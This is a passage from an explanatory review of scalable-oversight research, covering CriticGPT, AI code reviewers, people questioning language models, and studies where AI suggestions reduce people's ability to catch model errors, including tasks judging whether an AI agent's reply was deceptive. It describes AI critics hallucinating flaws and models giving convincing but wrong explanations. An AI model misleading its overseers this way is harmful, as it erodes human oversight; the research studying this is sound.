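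To test contractors and CriticGPT together, the team gave contractors a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often. The finished critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though contractors working alone still had the lowest rate of these.

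This is what one would expect if contractors mainly filtered the critic's output. They removed some bad comments but seldom found bugs that the critic had missed. Together, they still struck a better balance between completeness and false or trivial complaints than either did alone, and changing the length of CriticGPT's critiques never matched it. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, describes this as AI augmenting people's skills and warns that the critic's suggestions are not always correct. The paper calls the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs "still quite high".

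These comparisons are more trustworthy when raters agree with each other. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Agreement was highest on whether a critique mentioned the known bug, and lower on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or hallucinated a problem. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when judging ordinary low-rated code with no description of a bug. (In the study of summaries, labellers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful.) So the evidence that CriticGPT catches more inserted bugs than contractors is stronger than the evidence that contractors reduce its hallucinated flaws.

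### The answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors gave second opinions on "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated the answers similarly low only 6% of the time.

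The 24% refers only to answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques make people four times as likely to notice a bad answer. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and the critic flags 250 of them. If contractors mark down 24% of the flagged answers, they mark down 60. Contractors who reread all 1,000 without a critic and mark down 6% also mark down 60. With these invented numbers, the critic would save people from rereading 750 answers but would not lead them to any more bad ones.

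The contractors with critiques also saw a specific complaint, which may have made them stricter as well as better informed. The team does not report an independent check of whether the lower ratings were right. A like-for-like test would give two groups the same flagged answers, show the critiques to only one group, and have experts settle the disagreements.

Even so, the 24% shows that a critic trained on code could find problems in other kinds of answers that one person had judged perfect. Its critiques could also help decide which answers to recheck first. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores, contractors were more likely to find a problem and less likely to encounter a hallucinated one.

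### Choosing the correct program

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, McAleese and colleagues directly measured whether critiques helped people tell a correct program from an incorrect one. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult problems like those in programming competitions many times, until they had pairs of programs in which one passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to say which program was correct, without running the code. Some of them also saw a critique of each program, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

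This early critic did not use the search and wrote only one critique per program. The team suspects that the remaining bugs were too hard for it to find, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution and the critic had far less computation to work with. A stronger critic might do better, but the result shows that a method that helps people on ordinary code can fail on problems hard enough that people need the help.

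McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether the critiques lead to a better model, which was the purpose of the work. Testing this would require training one model on ratings that people gave with a critic's help and another on ratings they gave without it, then comparing the code that the two models write. Because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and that better ratings lead to a better model. They say this could be wrong because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and training can suffer if the same bias runs through all the ratings. For example, if a critic always overlooked one type of bug, people who relied on it might keep giving high ratings to code with that bug.

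### Automatic reviewers in everyday programming

CriticGPT reviewed short, isolated pieces of code, but real bugs can depend on several files at once. Trębacz and colleagues, who include one of CriticGPT's developers, write that it was not suitable for practical use. The reviewer they describe in 2025 can look through the whole code base and run the code. They tested whether this helps using GPT-5. When the model was given only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the code base and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The team then prioritized precision, arguing that programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

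OpenAI's reviewer checks every proposed code change inside the company, and 53% of its comments lead the author to change the code. It comments on 36% of changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of these comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both. The lower figure for Codex could mean that more of the comments are wrong, or that people are less inclined to rework code they did not write.

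In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments that three AI code reviewers left on popular Python projects, and counted how often someone on the project marked the discussion of a comment as resolved.

| Reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

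These rates look better than OpenAI's, but people can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code, or act on a comment without marking the discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions and found that developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

The ranking is also weak evidence of which tool finds the most bugs. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned missing or faulty functionality, compared with 88% for Cursor and Codex. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways of writing the code. People may agree more readily to a better description of a function than to a claim that the function is broken.

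In the same 470 discussions, developers said in 112 cases that the code was intentional. In another 67, they said that the reviewer was wrong, including four cases where it had commented on something that did not exist in the code. These discussions are not typical, because developers replied to only about 7% of the unresolved comments. Nobody knows how many of the rest were false alarms and how many were real problems that developers ignored. The paper also gives inconsistent dates for the period it covers, so it is hard to tell which versions of the tools it evaluates.

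*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what happened to the code. It used a language model to judge whether later edits had addressed each of more than 22,000 AI comments. The share addressed varied widely between tools. Comments were more likely to lead to an edit if they were short and included code, if they were attached to a specific block of changed lines, or if a developer had asked for the review. But one tool wrote 88% of the comments, and by default it used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. Cynthia and colleagues cite a study by Goldman and colleagues in which developers left 60 to 70% of AI comments unresolved, nearly the reverse of what Cynthia and colleagues found.

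These studies support part of the 2024 finding. AI reviewers raise points about real code that programmers consider worth acting on, and in OpenAI's case some of that code was written by a model. The two academic studies selected code changes by who reviewed them, not who wrote them, so they provide less evidence about AI-written code. None of this work shows how many of the errors people would have missed without the AI, because a colleague or a test might have caught the same bug later.

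Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer of OpenAI's accepted code changes now need bug fixes. They give no figures and had no comparison group, so better programming models could explain the trend. They also warn that teams may start treating a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. A company could measure the AI reviewer's effect by hiding its comments on a random share of code changes and comparing how many bugs turn up later in changes with and without visible comments.

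## Do people who question an AI model judge its answers better than the model alone?

A written critique covers only the points the critic raises, but a judge who can talk to the model can also ask about anything that seems doubtful, rephrase a question, or request a quotation to check. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a model answered more accurately than either they or the model did alone. Later experiments on unfamiliar subjects found no such advantage, and a reanalysis of the 2022 transcripts suggests that part of the gain came from people answering questions they already knew the answers to.

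### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues used a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, which the AI company Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything. The software gave the model the story for each QuALITY question, but not the question or the answer options, so people had to decide what to ask. A reset button cleared the model's memory of the conversation, which was useful because the model tended not to contradict itself and often gave later replies that fit an earlier mistake.

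Each participant answered 100 questions with the model, then 100 different questions without it or any other outside help, so any benefit from practice would have favoured the unaided scores.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, reasoning first (best of 20 attempts) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
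| Four such people, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored, on average, about ten points above the model's own best score. Bowman and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that models can help people with difficult questions, and that researchers can study scalable oversight with existing models. They do not think plain conversation would be enough to supervise a more capable model. The results come from only four people per task, after exclusions.

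The participants' notes describe how they questioned the model. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking about the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not influence them too early. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between, to see whether the model's answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations or looked in the story for distinctive words from its replies.

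This didn't always work. One question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian leadership. In one conversation, the model ranked democratic leadership first, authoritarian second and laissez-faire last. After a reset, it called authoritarian leadership the least effective. The participant chose democratic leadership. The contradiction was a reason to doubt the model, but neither reply pointed to the right answer.

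Access to the model also made people more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. Their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right on MMLU, but a better one on QuALITY. Even when the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY.

### Answer if you know, defer if you don't

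Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examination had helped participants succeed. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this in the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before an incorrect one, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model, with averages of 3.61 and 5.80, according to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference in either experiment.

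Recchia and colleagues think many MMLU participants used the answer-or-defer strategy. That strategy would have helped little on QuALITY, since nobody could know the answers without reading the story.

The number of messages is weak evidence on its own. People ask more about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so long conversations would go with wrong answers even if every extra message helped. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could have produced the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose that participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. An unaided score of 57% then means that they knew about 43 answers in 100 and guessed the other 57, getting about 14 right by luck. If they had replaced those guesses with the model's direct answers, which were right 57% of the time, they would have scored

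43 + 0.57 × 57 ≈ 75.5,

almost exactly the 75.4% they achieved. The match is partly luck, because a model is probably better at the questions people know than at the ones they don't. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, and only if people could have skimmed for the full five minutes and consulted the model as well. The actual participants scored 76.8%. The difference is small for an experiment of this size, but it is consistent with people getting something from the quotations they checked.

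The strategy works for as long as the person knows things that the model does not. If k is the share of questions the person knows, and m is the share of those that the model also gets right, the pair beats the model by

k × (1 − m).

The model's accuracy on the remaining questions doesn't affect this gain, because the person accepts all its answers to them, right or wrong. In the example below, the same person, who knows 43 answers in 100, works with three successively better models.

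| | Right on the 43 questions the person knows | Right on the other 57 | Model alone | Pair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 25 | 32 | 57 | 75 | 18 |
| Second model | 37 | 36 | 73 | 79 | 6 |
| Third model | 43 | 40 | 83 | 83 | 0 |

The person can't answer any of the 17 questions that the third model still gets wrong. To catch any of these errors, the person would have to notice a flaw in the model's reasoning or find outside evidence against its answer. A human overseeing a stronger model would have to do the same.

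The pair can also score lower than the model alone. Suppose the person mistakes guesses for knowledge on ten of the 57 unfamiliar questions and gets three right, where the third model would have got seven. The pair's score then drops from 83 to 79.

### Questioning the model on unfamiliar subjects

In both of their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues asked about surgery, Lojban and two areas of law, which most participants would know very little about. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online received four questions, one per subject, each with two possible answers. Participants talked to GPT-3.5, and the researchers gave them questioning techniques that had seemed to help Bowman's participants. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right, which fixed the model's score at 75% in advance.

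Before talking to the model, participants were right 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. Afterwards, those who had only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. The other half of the participants had also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score, and they did not improve significantly more or less than the other group. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

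In the extended version, Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 cases in which a participant answered correctly although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or both, so questioning can expose errors. But in another 20, the model had given the right answer when questioned, with no sign that the participant had caught a mistake. An overall accuracy of 71% also implies that participants rejected correct answers from the model roughly 100 times, more than the 72 times they improved on its direct answer.

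The researchers also tested whether a model could copy a participant's way of asking questions. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation on the same subject, told it to imitate that person's strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions. They had promised some participants a bonus if this raised the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Nobody earned it, but one participant with unusually long conversations raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the long exchanges mainly gave the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer. If so, the technique may add little to newer models that already reason at length before answering. It would also help little with a model that was consistently wrong or good at hiding its errors.

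Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources to check the model against. In the second experiment, they had more time and could use the web.

### Checking the answer online

In the main experiment, the 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks, for about $840. They read GPT-4's written answer to each question before researching it online, but could not talk to the model. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and the researchers told the freelancers that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

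Half of them also received research guidance from GPT-4, a list of six questions to look into, each with a priority. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the version with the word *klaku*. The guidance included looking up exactly what *klaku* meant and, as a lower priority, checking whether any idioms might affect the translation. This guidance resembles a critique, except that it listed places to look for errors without stating that there was one.

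| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| Freelancers with research guidance as well | 73% |
| Separate group of ten with web research only | 73% |

The guidance did not help. The researchers planned a sample large enough to be likely to detect an improvement of four questions out of 48. Scores varied so little between people that the result makes a benefit of more than about one percentage point unlikely on these questions. In the first of two recruitment waves, people with guidance did slightly but significantly worse than those without. In the second, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, the difference disappeared.

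The group without any AI had only ten people, and the researchers did not assign them to it at random. Their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Still, people without the AI, the AI without people and the two together had nearly the same average accuracy. The answer-or-defer strategy would have done better if people had known which questions they could answer correctly through their own research.

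Twenty minutes of online research made participants more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they did pick up some warning signs. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Finding no contradiction should make people more confident, but only to the extent that a search would have revealed an error. Suppose searches find contrary evidence for 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A search that finds none should then multiply the odds that the AI is right by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while one that finds some should divide them by 6. For every ten wrong answers, four searches would raise confidence and six would lower it by more, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall. In the experiment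 it rose, so either people gave too much weight to finding nothing or what they found online was misleading on these twelve questions.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but no group in the experiment did the research before seeing the AI's answer, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from seeing the answer early. The guidance was also mediocre. Experts reviewed it for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought that only 39% of the suggested questions, and 55% of those marked high priority, would help a non-expert find the right answer.

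Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of help on questions with two possible answers, and say their null results reveal little about stronger methods of scalable oversight, such as debate over several turns. Results might differ with expert judges or with questions that are easier to check. The models date from 2023, and a better one might write more useful guidance, though it would also make fewer errors for people to catch. The researchers think future studies should include open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published test in which a method of scalable oversight had beaten it with human judges and a leading model.

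### When pairs beat the better party

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many kinds of AI, not just language models, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

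| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI help usually made people more accurate, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This comparison slightly understates how well the pairs did, because the better of two measured scores is often higher partly by luck. Results varied widely between experiments. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference overall. That is discouraging for critiques, although probably few of these explanations were arguments against the AI's own answer.

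The pattern appears in two tasks from a single study, in both of which the AI was right 73% of the time. People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. People who identified birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The hotel figures nearly match those from Recchia's preliminary experiment, where the model scored 75%, people alone 55%, and people who only talked to the model 69%.

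The QuALITY result does not fit this pattern, because the model was clearly better than the unaided participants, yet participants working with the model still beat it. One possible reason is that a quotation from a story is easy to check. Another is that Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found such feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers describing the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected.

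Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results and found tentative evidence that pairs tended to do better, relative to the stronger party, when people received feedback. The evidence was stronger for experiments in which the AI also explained its answers. In those experiments, the average effect was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, though the positive figure rests on only 24 results and could be due to chance. They interpret this to mean that explanations help once people have learned from experience when the AI is reliable. If so, testing critiques on people who never find out whether they were correct may underestimate how useful critiques could become.

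But none of the experiments compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Bowman's participants also improved little with practice. Their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work, though they may have learned what they needed in the first few questions.

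For follow-up work, Bowman and colleagues proposed letting people practise on one task with known answers, then testing them on another without feedback. This would show whether learning about a model's mistakes on one subject helps people catch its mistakes on another.

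## What happens to human judgement when the AI assistant is wrong?

Average accuracy can hide how well people judge the questions an AI gets wrong, where a human judge is most needed. Some people accept AI advice even when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. They may gain accuracy on the questions the AI gets right and lose about as much on the questions it gets wrong.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern with 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims about facts in Wikipedia. The claims had been written to be hard to check. Some participants saw only the claims, while others also saw ten passages retrieved by a search system, or ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation.

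| Participants saw | Accuracy, all claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's explanations as with passages, and took much less time (1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5). They would have scored 78% by accepting every ChatGPT verdict. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

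This experiment used GPT-3.5, a ChatGPT model that is long out of date, but a much larger study from October 2026 found a similar pattern with newer models.

### Suggested answers on safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Depending on the item, people judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI agent's last message was deceptive, or which of two AI replies a user had preferred. Other items tested factual and cultural knowledge. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

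The study tested two forms of help:

- **Three candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw them in random order and without the model's confidence, because the researchers wanted to discourage people from simply taking the model's favourite.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash divided the item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit these and answered the remaining questions themselves. The model then either broke the unresolved parts down further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

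Both forms of help are suggested answers, not critiques. Even the subtasks often left people little to work out, because the model had already filled in 96% of them for the cultural questions.

Shi and colleagues measured human accuracy separately for two groups of items:

- q₁ is the share of human verdicts that are right when the model is right.
- q₀ is the share of human verdicts that are right when the model is wrong.

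If M is the share of items the model gets right, overall human accuracy is

M × q₁ + (1 − M) × q₀.

The second term, (1 − M) × q₀, is the share of all items on which a person would correct the model. Adding it to the model's own accuracy gives the ceiling,

M + (1 − M) × q₀,

which is the accuracy of a perfect chooser who always picks the right answer when either the person or the model has it.

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. For people without help, q₀ was 36.7%. With three candidate answers, it fell to 20.6%, while q₁ rose by 7.3 percentage points. For every 1,000 items, the human verdicts were right on about this many:

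| | Sonnet right (653 items) | Sonnet wrong (347 items) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with three candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, but people corrected only 71 of the model's mistakes instead of 127. The highest accuracy possible from choosing between their answers and the model's therefore fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%, which left less to gain from consulting people.

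With the subtasks, average human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But measured against Gemini's answers, q₀ fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while q₁ rose by 11.5 points. The average alone would make this form of help look like a modest success.

The average can be even more misleading when the model is better. The change in human accuracy with the three candidate answers, in percentage points, was

M × 7.3 − (1 − M) × 16.1,

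or a loss of 0.8 points with M at 65.3%. If M were 90% and the changes in q₁ and q₀ stayed the same, human accuracy would rise by 5 points, although people would still be much worse at catching the model's mistakes. With these figures, any model that is right more than about 69% of the time would make the help look beneficial.

The averages also combine very different tasks. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions, built from laws and medical sources, about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. The three candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that normally need a web search. The assistant could not search the web, so raters may have accepted its answers from memory instead of looking them up.

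When detailed robot plans were unsafe, people judged them correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the subtasks. The help made people more willing to let the robot proceed, so they wrongly rejected fewer safe plans but approved more unsafe ones.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish what the assistance caused. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no records showing that they assigned people at random. They also used a different model for each form of help, so the study can't separate any benefit of subtasks over candidate answers from any benefit of Gemini over Sonnet. They corrected faults in panel size and answer parsing that had distorted earlier comparisons, but some problems with the data remain.

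"Model wrong" refers to the model's answer in a separate test, not to the advice a rater saw. For two of the datasets, the model could search the web in that test but not when it was helping raters. The fall in q₀ is therefore not a pure measure of people following bad advice. Some labels are also debatable. In the 800 items about preferred replies, a rater counts as right if they agree with the person who took part in the original conversation, but raters did not see its earlier turns.

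Still, q₀ fell by about 15 points with both forms of help, and Si's crowdworkers showed a drop of the same size when ChatGPT was wrong.

### How people lose a correct judgement

In one item, an AI assistant gives advice that assumes the user is male. When the user asks for a definitive answer about their gender, the assistant says it has no information about it. The dataset labels this reply as deceptive because the assistant had already based its advice on an assumed gender. All three unassisted raters called the reply deceptive. The three assisted raters saw one suggestion that the reply was truthful and another that pointed out the earlier assumption, and two of them chose the "truthful" suggestion.

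When the model's top candidate answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters in Shi and colleagues' study seldom chose the right one. Among raters who chose one of the listed answers, only 11% chose correctly on the deception items and 16% on the items about preferred replies. Most of these choices were between two answers, so raters would have done much better by picking at random. They did not know which candidate the model ranked first, so the reasons it gave probably influenced them. People may also find these cases misleading anyway.

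Subtasks can lead people to the model's conclusion one step at a time. In another item, a user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art, and raters have to say which of two replies the user preferred. One reply addresses the worry directly and ends with a question. The other opens with general reassurance, then uses much of the same text. All three unassisted raters chose the first reply, as the user had. Gemini's subtasks were to decide which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, with the second reply already filled in for both. All three assisted raters chose the second reply, though one spent nearly six minutes on the item.

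The help can also mislead raters when the model's own answer is correct. One factual question asked for a Danish film director and gave clues about other people's birth years. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the subtasks didn't show that answer. Each of the three raters received a different starting fact and reached a different wrong director. One rater saw the right name as an unconfirmed suggestion in the first round, but the second round led them away from it.

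Shi and colleagues chose these examples from items where assistance changed people's verdicts most, so they show how the mistakes happen but not how often.

### The earlier test of the same two methods

Shi's team adapted both forms of help from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). That study involved more than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini, and covered 1,886 items from nine sources, including exam questions, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the items used for the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people were right 49.9% of the time.

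Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, only on items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy on the 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. That term seems too strong, because people did not become less accurate when the model was wrong. But the reliable part of the gain came from accepting good suggestions, not from catching mistakes. Participants also tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, which may be why Shi's team randomised the order.

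Dividing items into subtasks helped with factual questions and long stories, where the parts could be answered separately, but not with deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model wrote subtasks about the advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. The 122 items came from eight datasets, so each of these figures rests on few items. Shi's team later had the model state the overall goal and explain how each subtask related to it, but people still became worse at correcting the model.

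### Evidence without a verdict

To test what an assistant should show people if not its answer, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gave different groups different parts of the same AI fact-check. The material was 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as the truth.

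The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained whether the quotations supported each claim, and then gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

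The main comparison used the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, checked sentences with different kinds of help or none, and everyone could also search the web. The table shows results for five of the groups.

| Raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
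| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people most accurate when the AI was right but least accurate when it was wrong, so people were not clearly more accurate overall than with no help. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, because they helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

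Showing raters only the AI's verdict did not clearly worsen their judgements when the AI was wrong, although the result was close to significant. Adding a confidence score, or the quotations and reasoning behind the verdict, caused clear over-reliance. A likely reason is that raters who see only "inaccurate" still have to find out why, and an explanation makes that work seem already done. The AI's conclusions were also especially likely to be wrong on these sentences.

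Warnings did not stop people from relying too much on the AI. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the AI could mislead them, and labelled its verdicts as predictions that could be incorrect. In a follow-up, they offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to raters who were right at least 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than people without help.

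The good result for quotations also has a limit, because "AI wrong" means only that the final verdict was wrong. The fact-checker may have found the right passage and misread it, in which case a person who saw only the passage could still reach the right conclusion. Withholding the verdict helps in such cases, but it wouldn't protect people from an assistant that selected misleading quotations. Si's retrieved passages had a similar limit. The ten passages contained everything a person needed to judge 81.5% of the claims, but people who read them were right only 54% of the time on the claims ChatGPT got wrong.

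Si and colleagues also showed some people both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation. These people over-relied on ChatGPT less than those who saw only the explanation, but were no more accurate than those who saw only the passages. The same was true of another group, who saw ChatGPT's explanations of why the claim was true and why it was false. The explanation for the wrong side could be poor. One true claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. In arguing against it, ChatGPT counted proposed missions as visits and treated Neptune's 14 moons as a contradiction.

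Practice also changed the results in the DeepMind study. When Jain's team later tested the same pool of raters again, accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% over the full set of sentences. On the 280 hard ones, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full fact-check with verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate overall. Help that benefits newcomers may do nothing for experienced reviewers, or even make them less accurate.

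### Choosing between the person and the model

If people and AIs make different mistakes, a system could accept the AI's answer to some questions and the person's to others. Jain and colleagues did this by using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and the majority verdict of several human raters otherwise. They used the human verdict for only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about 15%.

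| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority verdict | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people deciding when its confidence was low | 89.3% |
| AI, with people using search results and quotations when its confidence was low | 91.3% |

The combination did better than either people or the AI alone because people were better than the AI where the AI was unsure. Their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences, and on 84.5% with the quotations.

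The last step, from 89.3% to 91.3%, overstates what the quotations added. People from the earlier experiments could take part again in the experiment that produced the 91.3%, so some raters had already practised. When the researchers later repeated the combination with practised raters who had no AI help, it reached 90.3%, though the number of ratings per sentence also differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The researchers had also chosen the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to make a threshold look better than it would on new sentences.

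Xu and colleagues also tried combining human and model judgements, but gained almost nothing. Their best combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, and the study was far too small to confirm a difference of that size. People were right when the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even on the items where the model was least confident, unaided people were less accurate than the model, so handing those items to them seldom helped.

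There was more to gain on Shi's items, because people without help were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of them. The ceiling, meaning the accuracy from always picking the correct answer when either gave it, was therefore 78.0%. The correlation between two judges' mistakes, which is 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 when their mistakes are unrelated, was 0.41 for people and a model but 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing correctly between the two models' answers would have given 74.9% accuracy on the test items, compared with 78.1 to 79.1% for one model and the people. People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

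These figures come from tasks chosen to leave room for improvement. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a trial model scored below 70%. They excluded several that current models had almost mastered, such as one on finding hidden backdoors in code, and people would have less to correct on those.

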